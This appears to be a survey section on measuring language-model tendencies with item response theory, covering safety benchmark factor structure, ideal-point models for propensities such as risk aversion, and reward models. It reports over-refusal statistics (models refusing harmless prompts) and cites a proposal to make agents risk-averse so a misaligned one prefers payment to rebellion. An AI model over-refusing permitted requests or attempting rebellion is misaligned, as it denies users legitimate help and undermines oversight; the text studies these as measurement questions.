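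Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" factors as the robust conclusion, because the evidence for exactly three is weaker. The comparative fit index, which by convention should exceed 0.95, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. Another common method, which keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data, gave three factors in one version and two in another. The team also fitted multidimensional IRT directly to 5,055 items. Adding a second trait raised the log-likelihood of held-out models' responses by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by only 2,286, but the Bayesian information criterion was best with two.

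### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

θ on HarmBench and θ on SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with θ on OR-Bench-Hard, where answering counts as a pass. So models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to be more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. A single factor therefore covers all three benchmarks, and "strictness" is a better name for it than "safety".

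Averaging the three scores without reversing any makes them partly cancel, because OR-Bench-Hard runs in the opposite direction to the other two. With 25 adaptively chosen items, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the ranking on that average with a correlation of 0.79, which rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard first. But the reversed average only measures strictness. Most users want a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and the unreversed average is closer to measuring that. It is harder to estimate with a short test because models differ less on it.

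A correlation of −0.7 also leaves about half of the variance unexplained, so some models may do well on both. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. These are some of their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with unsafe answers |
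|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit the trade-off. Qwen does well on both measures, and Airavata, a model built for India, does badly on both.

With 21 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. This excludes −0.67, so the small sample does not explain the disagreement with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. A more likely reason is that Hasan and Biswas have a separate category for answers that engage with a harmful prompt without giving harmful content, and they count these answers as safe. A model can therefore do well on harmful prompts without refusing, which is impossible on a benchmark that rewards only refusals. Hasan and Biswas's models are also mostly small and vary in quality, and a few like Airavata are enough to hide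 a trade-off among the rest.

We also cannot predict from a correlation across models what will happen when a developer changes one model. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes training models on example responses that explain what is wrong with a harmful request but leave out the explicit statement of refusal. These models refused fewer harmless prompts and remained comparably safe on four benchmarks of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The trade-off among existing models may therefore come largely from how developers have trained them.

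### A trait or a scoring method

The contextual harm factor rests on only two benchmarks, and their content is not very similar. AdvBench contains direct harmful requests, much like HarmBench, while Health-ORSC contains health questions. Both are scored by string matching, which none of the other six benchmarks uses. Do-Not-Answer is a similar case. It also contains harmful requests, but it shares a factor with TruthfulQA, and neither uses a general language model as its judge.

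String matching could by itself produce a factor shared by both benchmarks. Some models refuse with stock phrases such as "I cannot help with that", and others decline by changing the subject or offering general advice. Matching stock phrases would miss many of these indirect refusals on both benchmarks. The two θs would then correlate because both partly measure how a model words its refusals. Hasan and Biswas avoided keyword matching because it cannot reliably classify partial refusals or answers that open with a safety warning.

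The third factor's correlation of 0.65 with strictness suggests that it also reflects real refusals. The item-level fit uses the same scores, so it cannot separate real refusals from an effect of scoring. Rescoring the saved AdvBench and Health-ORSC responses with the HarmBench judge could separate them without new responses from the 134 models. If AdvBench then moved to the strictness factor, the third factor would mostly be a product of scoring.

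Outside safety, there is direct evidence that scoring can affect the apparent structure of a benchmark. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used the latent space item response model, which places models and items on a shared map:

log-odds of a pass = θ + β − distance between the model and the item.

Here β is the item's easiness. If θ + β = 1, a model 0.5 units from the item passes with probability 0.62, and a model 2 units away passes with probability 0.27. Two models with the same θ can therefore pass different items. The analyst doesn't have to name any traits in advance.

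Luo and colleagues fitted this to 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BBH, a reasoning benchmark. Items in the same task often clustered by their correct answer. On a set of 250 yes-or-no puzzles, one model got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, and another did the opposite. A trait that seems to measure reasoning could easily reflect a tendency to answer "Yes" instead.

They then tested 18 models on multiple-choice items from four benchmarks. They kept the prompt the same and changed only the scoring rule, which used either the probability of the option's text or the probability of its letter. Scoring the letter instead of the text modestly increased the clustering by correct answer, by 0.06 to 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect clustering.

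Correcting for such an effect statistically is risky. When Luo and colleagues estimated the effect of the letters and removed it from the models' scores, the correlation between the models' rankings and those from text scoring fell from about 0.98 to 0.88. This is another reason to rescore the AdvBench responses instead of adjusting for string matching afterwards.

### More than one trait inside HarmBench

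Stewart and colleagues asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains the results on HarmBench. They used HELM Safety's scores for 81 models. Three other sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety had average pass rates of 92–94%, which left too little variation to analyse. HarmBench had a pass rate of 67%. Its 398 usable items comprise 199 direct requests, 99 requests with a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

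The team hid a fifth of the responses, fitted various IRT models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They measured the error with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual response. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.693.

| Fit | Traits | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 |
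| Exploratory 2PL | 2 | 0.287 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 3 | 0.284 |
| Rasch, one trait per request type | 3 | 0.263 |
| 2PL, one trait per request type | 3 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, one trait per harm topic | 7 | 0.255 |

Giving each of the three request types its own trait reduced the log-loss to 0.258, from 0.322 for the best single-trait result. In other words, the typical probability given to the actual response rose from 0.72 to 0.77. The three-trait fit was better on all five random splits of the data.

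The result for the one-trait 2PL is strange. The Rasch model is a 2PL with equal discriminations, so a 2PL can always fit the training responses at least as well. Extra parameters can make predictions worse through overfitting, but an overfitted 2PL should fit the training responses very well. The published values of the Akaike information criterion, which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, imply a training log-loss of about 0.47 for the 2PL and 0.31 for the Rasch model. The 2PL therefore fit the training responses worse, which rules out overfitting. The fitting procedure failed to find a good solution, even though the team tried twenty random starting points on each split.

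The exploratory fits have a milder form of this problem. An exploratory fit with three traits includes the fit by request type as a special case, yet its training log-loss is higher (0.24 compared with 0.23). Ten traits also fit the training responses no better than two. The priors may be limiting the larger fits. Whatever the cause, the lack of improvement beyond two traits is not good evidence that two are enough.

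Despite this problem, the evidence still counts against a single trait, because the Rasch fits lead to the same conclusion. Their log-loss fell from 0.330 with one trait to 0.263 with three.

Much of the separation comes from the copyright items. The trait for direct requests correlates at 0.785 with the trait for requests with context, but at only 0.451 with the copyright trait. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces song lyrics depends mostly on what it memorised in training. When they removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one on every split, but the log-losses were much closer, at 0.278 for two traits and 0.293 for one. The one-trait fit was again a 2PL, so poor fitting could explain part of the remaining gap.

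### One dominant factor in MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of models from five developers on MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages that cover 18 categories of harm. They ran each prompt ten times. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above the threshold of 3 they had set beforehand for using a single trait. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

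A high ratio does not rule out a second trait. If half of the items depend on one trait and half on another, and the two traits have a correlation of φ, the ratio is (1 + φ) / (1 − φ), ignoring noise in the individual items. A ratio of 3 corresponds to φ = 0.5, a ratio of 3.31 to 0.54 and a ratio of 7.37 to 0.76. Two traits that share only a quarter of their variance can therefore pass the cut-off.

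HarmBench without its copyright items would pass easily. With 199 direct requests, 99 requests with context and a correlation of 0.785, the ratio would be about 9.6, again ignoring noise. The same responses could therefore have one dominant factor by Zhang and colleagues' criterion but need two traits by Stewart and colleagues' criterion. One trait may be enough to rank models roughly even when two predict individual responses better.

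Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the range of items each study used. MultiJail has no copyright category, no questions that test truthfulness and no matching harmless requests, so it cannot reveal most of the distinctions that the other two groups found. Where the items are comparable, the results are fairly close. After fitting one trait, Zhang and colleagues found almost no leftover correlation between prompts in the same harm category (0.03 on average). In HarmBench, the traits for topics other than copyright mostly correlate at 0.65 to 0.85, and using seven topics predicts hardly better than using three request types. Models that refuse one kind of plainly harmful request usually refuse the others too.

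The choice of models also matters. The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, most of them run at four settings that control how random the responses are. Changing the setting barely changes a model's θ, so the ratio of 7.37 is only slightly stronger evidence than a ratio from 16 models would be. By contrast, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used 114 models chosen so that no two models' patterns of correct answers correlated at 0.8 or more. On MultiJail, some Grok configurations gave unsafe responses up to 28% of the time, while no configuration from another developer exceeded 12%. A group of models that does worse on nearly everything can create a large first factor even if the remaining models differ in more complicated ways.

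Zhang and colleagues interpret the dominant factor as a sign that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. The correlations alone don't show this. If developers who train carefully against fraud also train carefully against violence, refusals of the two will correlate across models even if each model uses a separate mechanism for each. Evidence about mechanisms has to come from inside the models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) provides such evidence for open-weight models. It found that refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge share a component, and that each type also has components of its own.

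### Adding tests of reasoning

The number and nature of the traits change again when the items include tests of ability. In *BenchMIRT* (2026), the research institute Ai2 fitted multidimensional IRT to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was for. Ai2 found two main dimensions, which it identified as safety and general reasoning, and found them again when it repeated the analysis from scratch.

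Most jailbreak and harmful-request benchmarks correlated strongly with the safety dimension, with absolute correlations of 0.84 to 0.91. At this broad level, most refusals of harmful requests again look like one trait. Within HarmBench, only the copyright items were more associated with reasoning, which is consistent with Stewart and colleagues' findings.

Scores on two benchmarks that evaluators commonly count as safety tests depended mainly on reasoning. BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and only 0.06, in absolute value, with safety. Many of its questions require a model to keep track of who did what, so a low score may reflect confusion more than bias. WMDP, which rewards a lack of dangerous knowledge, had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning.

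The two dimensions also helped predict individual responses. Using them, Ai2 predicted 79% of held-out responses correctly, compared with 70% when it assumed that a model would do as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly held-out questions.

The results for harmless requests complicate the trade-off described earlier. WildJailbreak includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and these leaned toward the reasoning dimension instead of the opposite end of the safety dimension. XSTest, which has equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, was split between the two dimensions. Over-refusal may therefore be partly a failure of understanding, in which a weaker model reacts to an alarming word and misses what the user is asking. All 100 models in this analysis came out by March 2025. If newer models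 rarely misunderstand such prompts, their remaining differences in over-refusal should depend more on how strict their developers made them.

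## Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

More ability never makes a model less likely to pass a test item, but more caution can. A model that is too cautious turns down good bets and withholds answers it knows, while one that is not cautious enough takes bad bets and makes up answers.

The 2PL works when each item tests for only one of these faults. For example, reversing the scores for harmless requests puts them on the same scale as harmful ones. But on some items a model can go wrong in either direction. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A model that is slightly too averse to risk takes the $10, and an extremely reckless one takes the chance of $500. The probability of choosing the best option therefore rises with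 risk aversion and then falls, a shape that no 2PL curve can have.

### Ideal points

Psychologists ran into this problem when they began to measure attitudes. Suppose a questionnaire contains the statement "I enjoy taking a small risk now and then". A very timid person disagrees with it, and so does a daredevil, who finds it too tame. Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, explain that people can disagree in this way "from below" or "from above". Models that allow for both are known as ideal-point or unfolding models. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) uses a simple one, in which the probability of agreeing is

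P = e^(−½(kθ + d)²).

With k = 1 and d = −1, the probability is 1 for a person at θ = 1. It falls to 0.61 at θ = 0 or 2, and to 0.14 at θ = −1 or 3.

*Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* (Tay and Ng, 2018) compares an ability item to a hurdle that anyone with enough ability clears. People describing themselves instead check whether a statement matches them. Thurstone proposed ideal-point models for attitudes, but they fell out of favour because rating scales were easier to score. Researchers using them dropped statements from the middle of the scale, reversed the scores for statements at one end, and added up the ratings.

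Using the wrong kind of model can produce false results. If people answer by matching, factor analysis can find two traits where there is only one. Tay and Ng describe the opposite mistake in simulations where more of a trait always raised the score, but ideal-point scoring found curved relationships that did not exist. *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items* notes that one-sided models are simpler to estimate and generally work well for personality. So it is worth checking whether a test needs a two-sided model.

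### Multiplying two curves

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapted the idea to tasks that a model can succeed or fail at. Each item has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and a model is likely to succeed if its θ lies between them. They call this range the ideal band. Their formula starts as the product of two 2PL curves, one rising and one falling:

P = σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ)).

The product is the chance of clearing two independent hurdles, one for having enough of the tendency and one for not having too much.

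For a band from −2 to 4 with a = 1, both curves equal σ(3) = 0.95 at the midpoint, θ = 1, so P = 0.91. At θ = −2, the rising curve is at 0.5 and the falling one is close to 1, so P is about 0.5, as it is in the 2PL at an item's difficulty. But for a narrow band from 0 to 1, P is only 0.39 at the midpoint and 0.37 at the limits. According to this formula, no model could do well on the item, because its band is narrow.

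To see why this is wrong, suppose a model has to choose whichever of two pots, one red and one blue, holds more money, and that it may prefer one of the colors. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, only a strong preference for red leads to the wrong choice. Models with a wider range of preferences will therefore get the $200 item right, but a model that prefers blue should get both items right every time.

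The obvious fix is to divide the product by its value at the midpoint, σ(ar)², where r is half the width of the band. The peak is then always 1. But this also raises the values at the limits, from 0.37 to 0.94 for the narrow band, so the limits no longer mark where success becomes doubtful. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore make the curves steeper when the band is narrow, by replacing a with

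a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1.

They then divide by the new midpoint value, which gives the full formula:

P = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)².

They call this the 2x2PL. The table shows the effect of each step when a = 1.

| Step | Band −2 to 4: midpoint | Band −2 to 4: limits | Band 0 to 1: midpoint | Band 0 to 1: limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two curves | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
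| Divided by the midpoint value | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.94 |
| With the steeper slope as well | 1 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.52 |

For the band from −2 to 4, r is 3 and a′ is e^(1/3) ≈ 1.40. The probability of success is 1 at θ = 1, about 0.5 at θ = −2, and 0.20 at θ = −3. With a = 1, the probability at either limit of the band is between 0.5 and 0.566, whatever the band's width.

If a model cannot have too much of a trait, as with ability, the upper limit is infinite. The falling curve and the midpoint value then both tend to 1, a′ tends to a, and the formula becomes σ(a(θ − b_l)), which is the ordinary 2PL. Ability is therefore a special case of the two-sided model.

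An item needs both a lower and an upper limit because its midpoint alone doesn't show how wide the band between them is. For example, an arithmetic question that a model can answer whatever its attitude to risk has a band from minus infinity to infinity. A choice between a certain $100 and a 50% chance of $201 requires almost exact risk neutrality, so its band is narrow, but both bands are centred on 0.

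The steeper slope makes the formula behave well at the limits, but nobody estimated it from data, and it makes success just outside a narrow band very unlikely. The chance of success one unit outside the band is 0.20 for the band from −2 to 4, but about 1 in 1,500 for the band from 0 to 1, where a′ is 7.4. A single unexpected success on a narrow item can therefore move the estimate of θ a long way, even if it happened only because the band was slightly misplaced.

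The curve is also symmetric about its midpoint when both sides share a slope, as they do in the experiments. Lei and Rodriguez criticise the most popular ideal-point model in psychology for assuming the same symmetry, which they think rarely holds in practice.

### Limits from a rubric instead of a population

An ordinary IRT fit estimates item parameters from many models' responses. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead get each item's limits from a written rubric that describes seven levels of a propensity, from −3 to +3. GPT-4.1 reads the rubric and the item. Working down from 0, it judges at each level whether an agent with that much bias would still choose the unbiased option more than half the time. The lower limit is the last level at which the agent would. GPT-4.1 finds the upper limit in the same way, working up from 0.

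Once the limits are known, one model's responses are enough to estimate its θ by maximum likelihood. In a simulation with 1,000 items and a true θ of −1.5, the estimate was −1.51. This method needs no calibration sample, and adding twenty cautious models to the study would not change the other models' θ. Zero also has a fixed meaning. On the risk scale, it describes a model that always chooses the option with the highest expected value, whereas in an ordinary fit it is the average of the models in the sample.

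The drawback is that the results depend entirely on the rubric and the model that applies it. A 2PL fit adjusts an item's parameters when the responses to it are unexpected, but here the responses cannot correct a misplaced limit. If GPT-4.1 tends to set limits too high, every model's θ will also be too high.

The rubric's levels are not evenly spaced either. Romero and colleagues give these examples for risk aversion in a later version of the rubric:

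| Level | Turns down | In favour of | Expected value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 50% chance of $220 | Certain $100 | 10% of the certain amount |
| +2 | 50% chance of $500 | Certain $100 | 150% |
| +3 | 99% chance of $10,000 | Certain $950 | 942% |

The formula treats the steps between these levels as equal.

The rubric also decides which choice counts as unbiased, and some people want a different standard. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, want AI agents to be averse to risk. Their reasoning is that a misaligned agent of this kind may prefer a modest, reliable payment from humans to a risky attempt at rebellion. But they don't want an agent that refuses every gamble, so they aim for a specific degree of caution, given by the utility function

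u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), with x in dollars.

This agent values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, so it would rather have a certain $40. It would also take a certain $100 over a 50% chance of $500, which puts it at +2 or above in the table. But it is almost risk-neutral with small sums. It prefers a 50% chance of $2.20 to a certain $1, although this is the +1 gamble with every amount divided by 100. No single θ on the rubric's scale describes this agent, even though its choices are consistent.

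### Twelve models and seven prompts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o, o1 and ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They studied four propensities:

- a preference for red over blue
- risk aversion
- extraversion, as opposed to introversion
- ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to speak confidently on matters one knows nothing about

Each propensity had about 350 multiple-choice items, which were easy enough that errors would mostly reflect bias rather than a lack of ability. In one item, the model chooses between a red car that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2. The yellow car is the right choice, and the annotated band runs from −2 to +2.

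Each model took the items once without a system prompt and once with each of seven system prompts, which set target biases from −3 to +3. The team calculated the correlation between the target bias and the estimated θ. It was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. The correlation reached 0.9 on all twelve models for colour, but on only four for introversion and extraversion.

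A high correlation does not mean that a model reached the requested level, as these estimates of θ show.

| Model and propensity | Prompt −3 | Prompt −2 | Prompt 0 | Prompt +2 | Prompt +3 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-14B, red over blue | −2.34 | −1.72 | −0.04 | 1.74 | 2.59 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2, ultracrepidarianism | −1.64 | −1.56 | −0.61 | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, risk aversion | −1.35 | 3.64 | −0.01 | 1.40 | 3.63 | 0.41 |

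Ministral followed the colour prompts closely. Llama 3.2's estimates moved in the right direction but stayed below zero even when the prompt asked for extreme overconfidence. Qwen's estimated risk aversion was highest when the prompt asked for a strong preference for risk. Similarly, the prompt for extreme introversion gave two models estimates of 2.74 and 3.16, close to the extraverted end of the scale. The estimates alone don't show whether these models misunderstood the prompts or the items failed to detect their behaviour.

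Even the good results are less impressive than they look, because the prompts contain explicit decision rules. For example, the +2 prompt for risk aversion tells the model to choose the safer option unless the risky one has a massive advantage, such as more than 200% of its expected value. The rubric defines its levels similarly. A high correlation therefore mainly shows that a model can apply a written rule and that the items detect when it does.

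### Predicting success on other benchmarks

If propensities affect performance, knowing them should help predict which questions a model gets right. To test this, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained two versions of a random forest classifier to predict each model's successes and failures. One used only annotations of the 18 abilities that each question demands, and the other also used the annotated propensity bands. They compared the two by AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

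The first test used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. A model that is too eager to answer should do badly on the unanswerable ones. Adding the bands for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69.

A harder test used six existing benchmarks designed without propensities in mind, including law-school and civil-service exams. When the classifier had been trained on other questions from the same benchmark, adding the bands barely changed the AUROC (+0.0015, p = 0.38). When the benchmark was new to the classifier, the bands raised the AUROC by 0.019 (p = 0.0068), with gains for ten of the twelve models. The bands may add little on familiar kinds of question because the classifier can recognise them from the ability annotations alone.

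The gain is small, and the p-value probably overstates the evidence for it. The test treats the twelve models as independent, but they all answered the same questions from the same six benchmarks, and the classifiers used the same annotations.

The result also supports only part of the method, because the classifier uses the annotated bands as descriptions of the questions but does not use the 2x2PL formula or any model's estimated θ. The result does provide some evidence for using two limits, since replacing each band with its midpoint lowered the AUROC on new benchmarks by 0.007 to 0.008. But Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do not report whether the two-sided curve fits the responses better than a one-sided curve.

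### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the approach to 28 propensities. These include risk aversion, impatience, the need for power, the Big Five personality traits, narcissism and ten values such as tradition and security. Their test battery has a rubric for each propensity and 8,376 items in total. The number of items per propensity ranges from 48 for conformity to 420 for half of the propensities. The battery does not yet include measurements of any AI model.

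GPT-4o wrote the items, and each item is supposed to separate two neighbouring levels. For example, an item that separates +2 from +3 has the label [−3, +2], because agents at +2 or below should choose the right option. GPT-5.1 then read each item and the rubric, without seeing the label, and assigned its own band. Its band matched the label exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both limits were within one level of the label's for 83.2%.

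These overall agreement rates don't show that GPT-5.1 could tell stronger biases from milder ones, though it may have done so to some extent. The six labels are equally common: [−3, 0], [−3, +1] and [−3, +2] for items that test for too much of a tendency, and [−2, +3], [−1, +3] and [0, +3] for items that test for too little. An annotator that could tell only whether an item tests for too much or too little could always answer [−3, +1] for the first kind and [−1, +3] for the second. It would match a third of the labels exactly and be within one level on all of them. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on both counts.

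Agreement was lowest where the battery most needs it.

| Label | Separates | Identical | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, 0] | 0 from +1 | 8.8% | 71.8% |
| [−3, +1] | +1 from +2 | 33.4% | 89.8% |
| [−3, +2] | +2 from +3 | 52.5% | 96.5% |
| [−2, +3] | −2 from −3 | 59.7% | 96.0% |
| [−1, +3] | −1 from −2 | 21.0% | 82.7% |
| [0, +3] | 0 from −1 | 7.7% | 62.5% |

The items that separate no bias from a mild bias matched less than a tenth of the time. Most models without a special prompt probably lie in this part of the scale, since 44 of the 48 estimates for such models in the earlier experiments were between −1.2 and 1.2.

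Part of the mismatch may arise because the rubrics and the labels define upper limits differently. An upper limit of +1 means in the rubrics that an agent fails the task once its bias reaches +1, but in the labels +1 is the last level at which the agent still succeeds. An annotator that follows the rubrics' wording would therefore extend [−3, 0] to [−3, +1], and GPT-5.1 did tend to extend labels that stop at 0. But it also shortened many of the longer labels, which this difference does not explain.

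Agreement also varied widely between propensities. GPT-5.1 matched 62.1% of the labels for cooperativeness but 6.2% for psychopathy. For universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature), 54.4% of the bands were within one level. Even perfect agreement would show only that the materials are consistent with each other, because the items and the annotations come from the same rubrics. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the bands.

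Each of the six labels extends to one end of the scale, so every item tests for a bias in only one direction. The two-sided formula is hardly necessary for such items, since a 2PL with a known difficulty would work as well. The formula could even introduce an error, because the −3 in [−3, +2] means that there is no lower limit within the scale. If someone enters −3 as a real limit, with a = 1, the formula gives an agent at −3 a 52% chance of success, instead of the 99% it would have without a lower limit. Combining items of opposite kinds can still show whether a model has too much or too little of a tendency, but the battery cannot test the 2x2PL's main claim, that success on a single item rises and then falls.

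### Prompted and trained tendencies

The experiments with seven prompts show that the scale detects biases written into a prompt. Evaluators mostly want to know about tendencies that a model acquired in training and shows without being asked. It is not obvious that the scale also measures these.

Dhoot and colleagues described a cautious character in a list of first-person statements and gave the list to four models as a system prompt. All four followed it about equally well. The researchers then trained each model to behave as if the prompt were always there. The two Gemma models ended up close to their prompted versions, while the two Qwen models improved much less. How well a model follows a prompt is therefore a poor indication of how strongly training has instilled the same tendency.

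Training can also make a tendency too strong. On gambles chosen to test whether a model had learned the right degree of caution, the larger trained Gemma model was too cautious every time. A test that only rewarded caution would have missed this.

Prompts can also change more than the tendency they name. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, told models to act for a user who likes or dislikes risk, and then asked about unrelated choices such as the colour of a phone case. The colour choices changed too. Even when the model was told that the user had no colour preference, switching the user's attitude to risk shifted the probabilities by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of the test cases, depending on the model.

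They also tried choices between red and blue. With no colour preference stated, two models shifted on more than four-fifths of the items, and two others on almost none. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built scales that include both risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, but they tested each set of prompts only on the matching items. Running the risk prompts on the colour items would show whether the prompts shift one propensity or several at once.

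In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the same conclusion by changing four models' internal activity directly instead of prompting them. They measured the effect with questionnaires about personality and risk, and with games in which a player collects rewards until losing or deciding to stop. The effect depended on how they derived the change.

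| Source of the change | Effect on questionnaires | Effect on games |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking or matching Big Five personality | Clear in 31 of 40 tests | Clear in 0 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | Weak and inconsistent | Clear in 16 of 16 tests |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | Clear in 24 of 32 tests | Clear in 11 of 16 tests |

Changes derived from a model's own choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. Instructions seemed to affect both kinds of measurement, but only 32% of their effect on the games remained after the team removed superficial cues, such as a push toward larger numbers. The prompts in the 2x2PL experiments are also instructions with explicit rules, so they may work partly through similar cues.

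Models do seem to have tendencies of their own, though. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* by Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), six models without persona prompts steered a drone, prioritised patients and invested money. Each model first rated how risky the situation was and then chose an action, so the analysis could separate its attitude to risk from its perception of risk. Five of the models ranked in the same order of boldness on all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious on the other two. The probability that at least five of the six models would keep the same order on all three tasks by chance is below 1 in 2,000.

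*EigenBench* (2025) found that such differences between models persist when the prompt changes, but that the prompt has a larger effect. It combined five models with five prompts, four of which assigned a persona. The prompt explained 79% of the variance in how other models rated the responses, and the model explained 21%. Training also seems to shift these tendencies. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism than models with only pre-training. But these are questionnaire scores, which can change without a change in behaviour.

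The unprompted results from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues come closest to testing whether the 2x2PL captures such tendencies, and for risk aversion the fit is poor. They measure fit with a pseudo-R², where 0 normally means no better than predicting the same success rate for every item. It was 0.07 or less for ten of the twelve models when unprompted, but above 0.8 for all twelve with the +3 prompt. GPT-4o and o1 both had an unprompted estimate of −1.34 with a standard error of only 0.02, yet the curve fit slightly worse than a constant success rate. The standard error is calculated on the assumption that the curve is right, so it can be small even when the curve describes a model badly.

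Because the pseudo-R² is low, the unprompted estimates of risk aversion are not yet a sound basis for comparing models. These models may still have an attitude to risk. The pseudo-R² could be low because a model that is close to neutral may make only a few scattered errors, which no position on the scale would explain. A better test would take versions of one model that developers had trained to different degrees of caution and check whether the unprompted estimates put them in the right order.

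## Preferences read from choices and stated opinions

In the tests of risk aversion, the best option was the one with the highest expected value. When an AI model chooses between two films or two policies, neither option is correct, so the choice can't be scored as right or wrong. Researchers can instead fit a statistical model to the choices, or place each AI model on a scale of opinion, as political scientists do with legislators.

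### Choosing between two options

In Thurstone's model, each option's value varies from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution, and the option with the higher value wins. If option i has mean μᵢ and variance sᵢ², then

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With a difference of 1 and both variances equal to 1, the better option wins 76% of the time. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version with a logistic curve:

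P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ) = σ(λᵢ − λⱼ).

Each option has a positive strength π, and λ is its logarithm. An option of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 with probability 0.75, and the two are 1.10 logits apart.

This is the Rasch formula with a second option in place of the test-taker, but the connection goes deeper. Suppose a test-taker takes two Rasch items and passes exactly one. The odds of passing an item are e^(θ − b), so, given local independence, the odds that the test-taker passed item 1 and not item 2 are

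e^(θ − b₁) / e^(θ − b₂) = e^(b₂ − b₁).

The θ cancels. The table shows this for items of difficulty 0 and 1.

| θ | Passes only the easy item | Passes only the hard item | Share of single passes on the easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.73 |

A much stronger test-taker is less likely to pass only one of two items, but when that happens, the odds of which item it was are the same as for any other test-taker. Under the Rasch model, these outcomes therefore follow the Bradley–Terry model, with λ = −b for each item. By the same argument, if exactly one of two models passes an item, the odds that it was the first model depend only on θ₁ − θ₂.

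In the 2PL, θ cancels out of a comparison between two items only if they have the same discrimination. Suppose both items have difficulty 0, but their discriminations are 0.5 and 2. Among test-takers who pass exactly one of the two, those at θ = 1 pass the item with discrimination 2 82% of the time, and those at θ = −1 do so 18% of the time. Which item is more likely to be passed therefore depends on the test-taker. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for the chooser, so it suits the choices of one model, or of a group whose members largely agree.

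### Reward models

Developers use the same formula to train language models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe the usual stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. A standard reward model gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y) and assumes that

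P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

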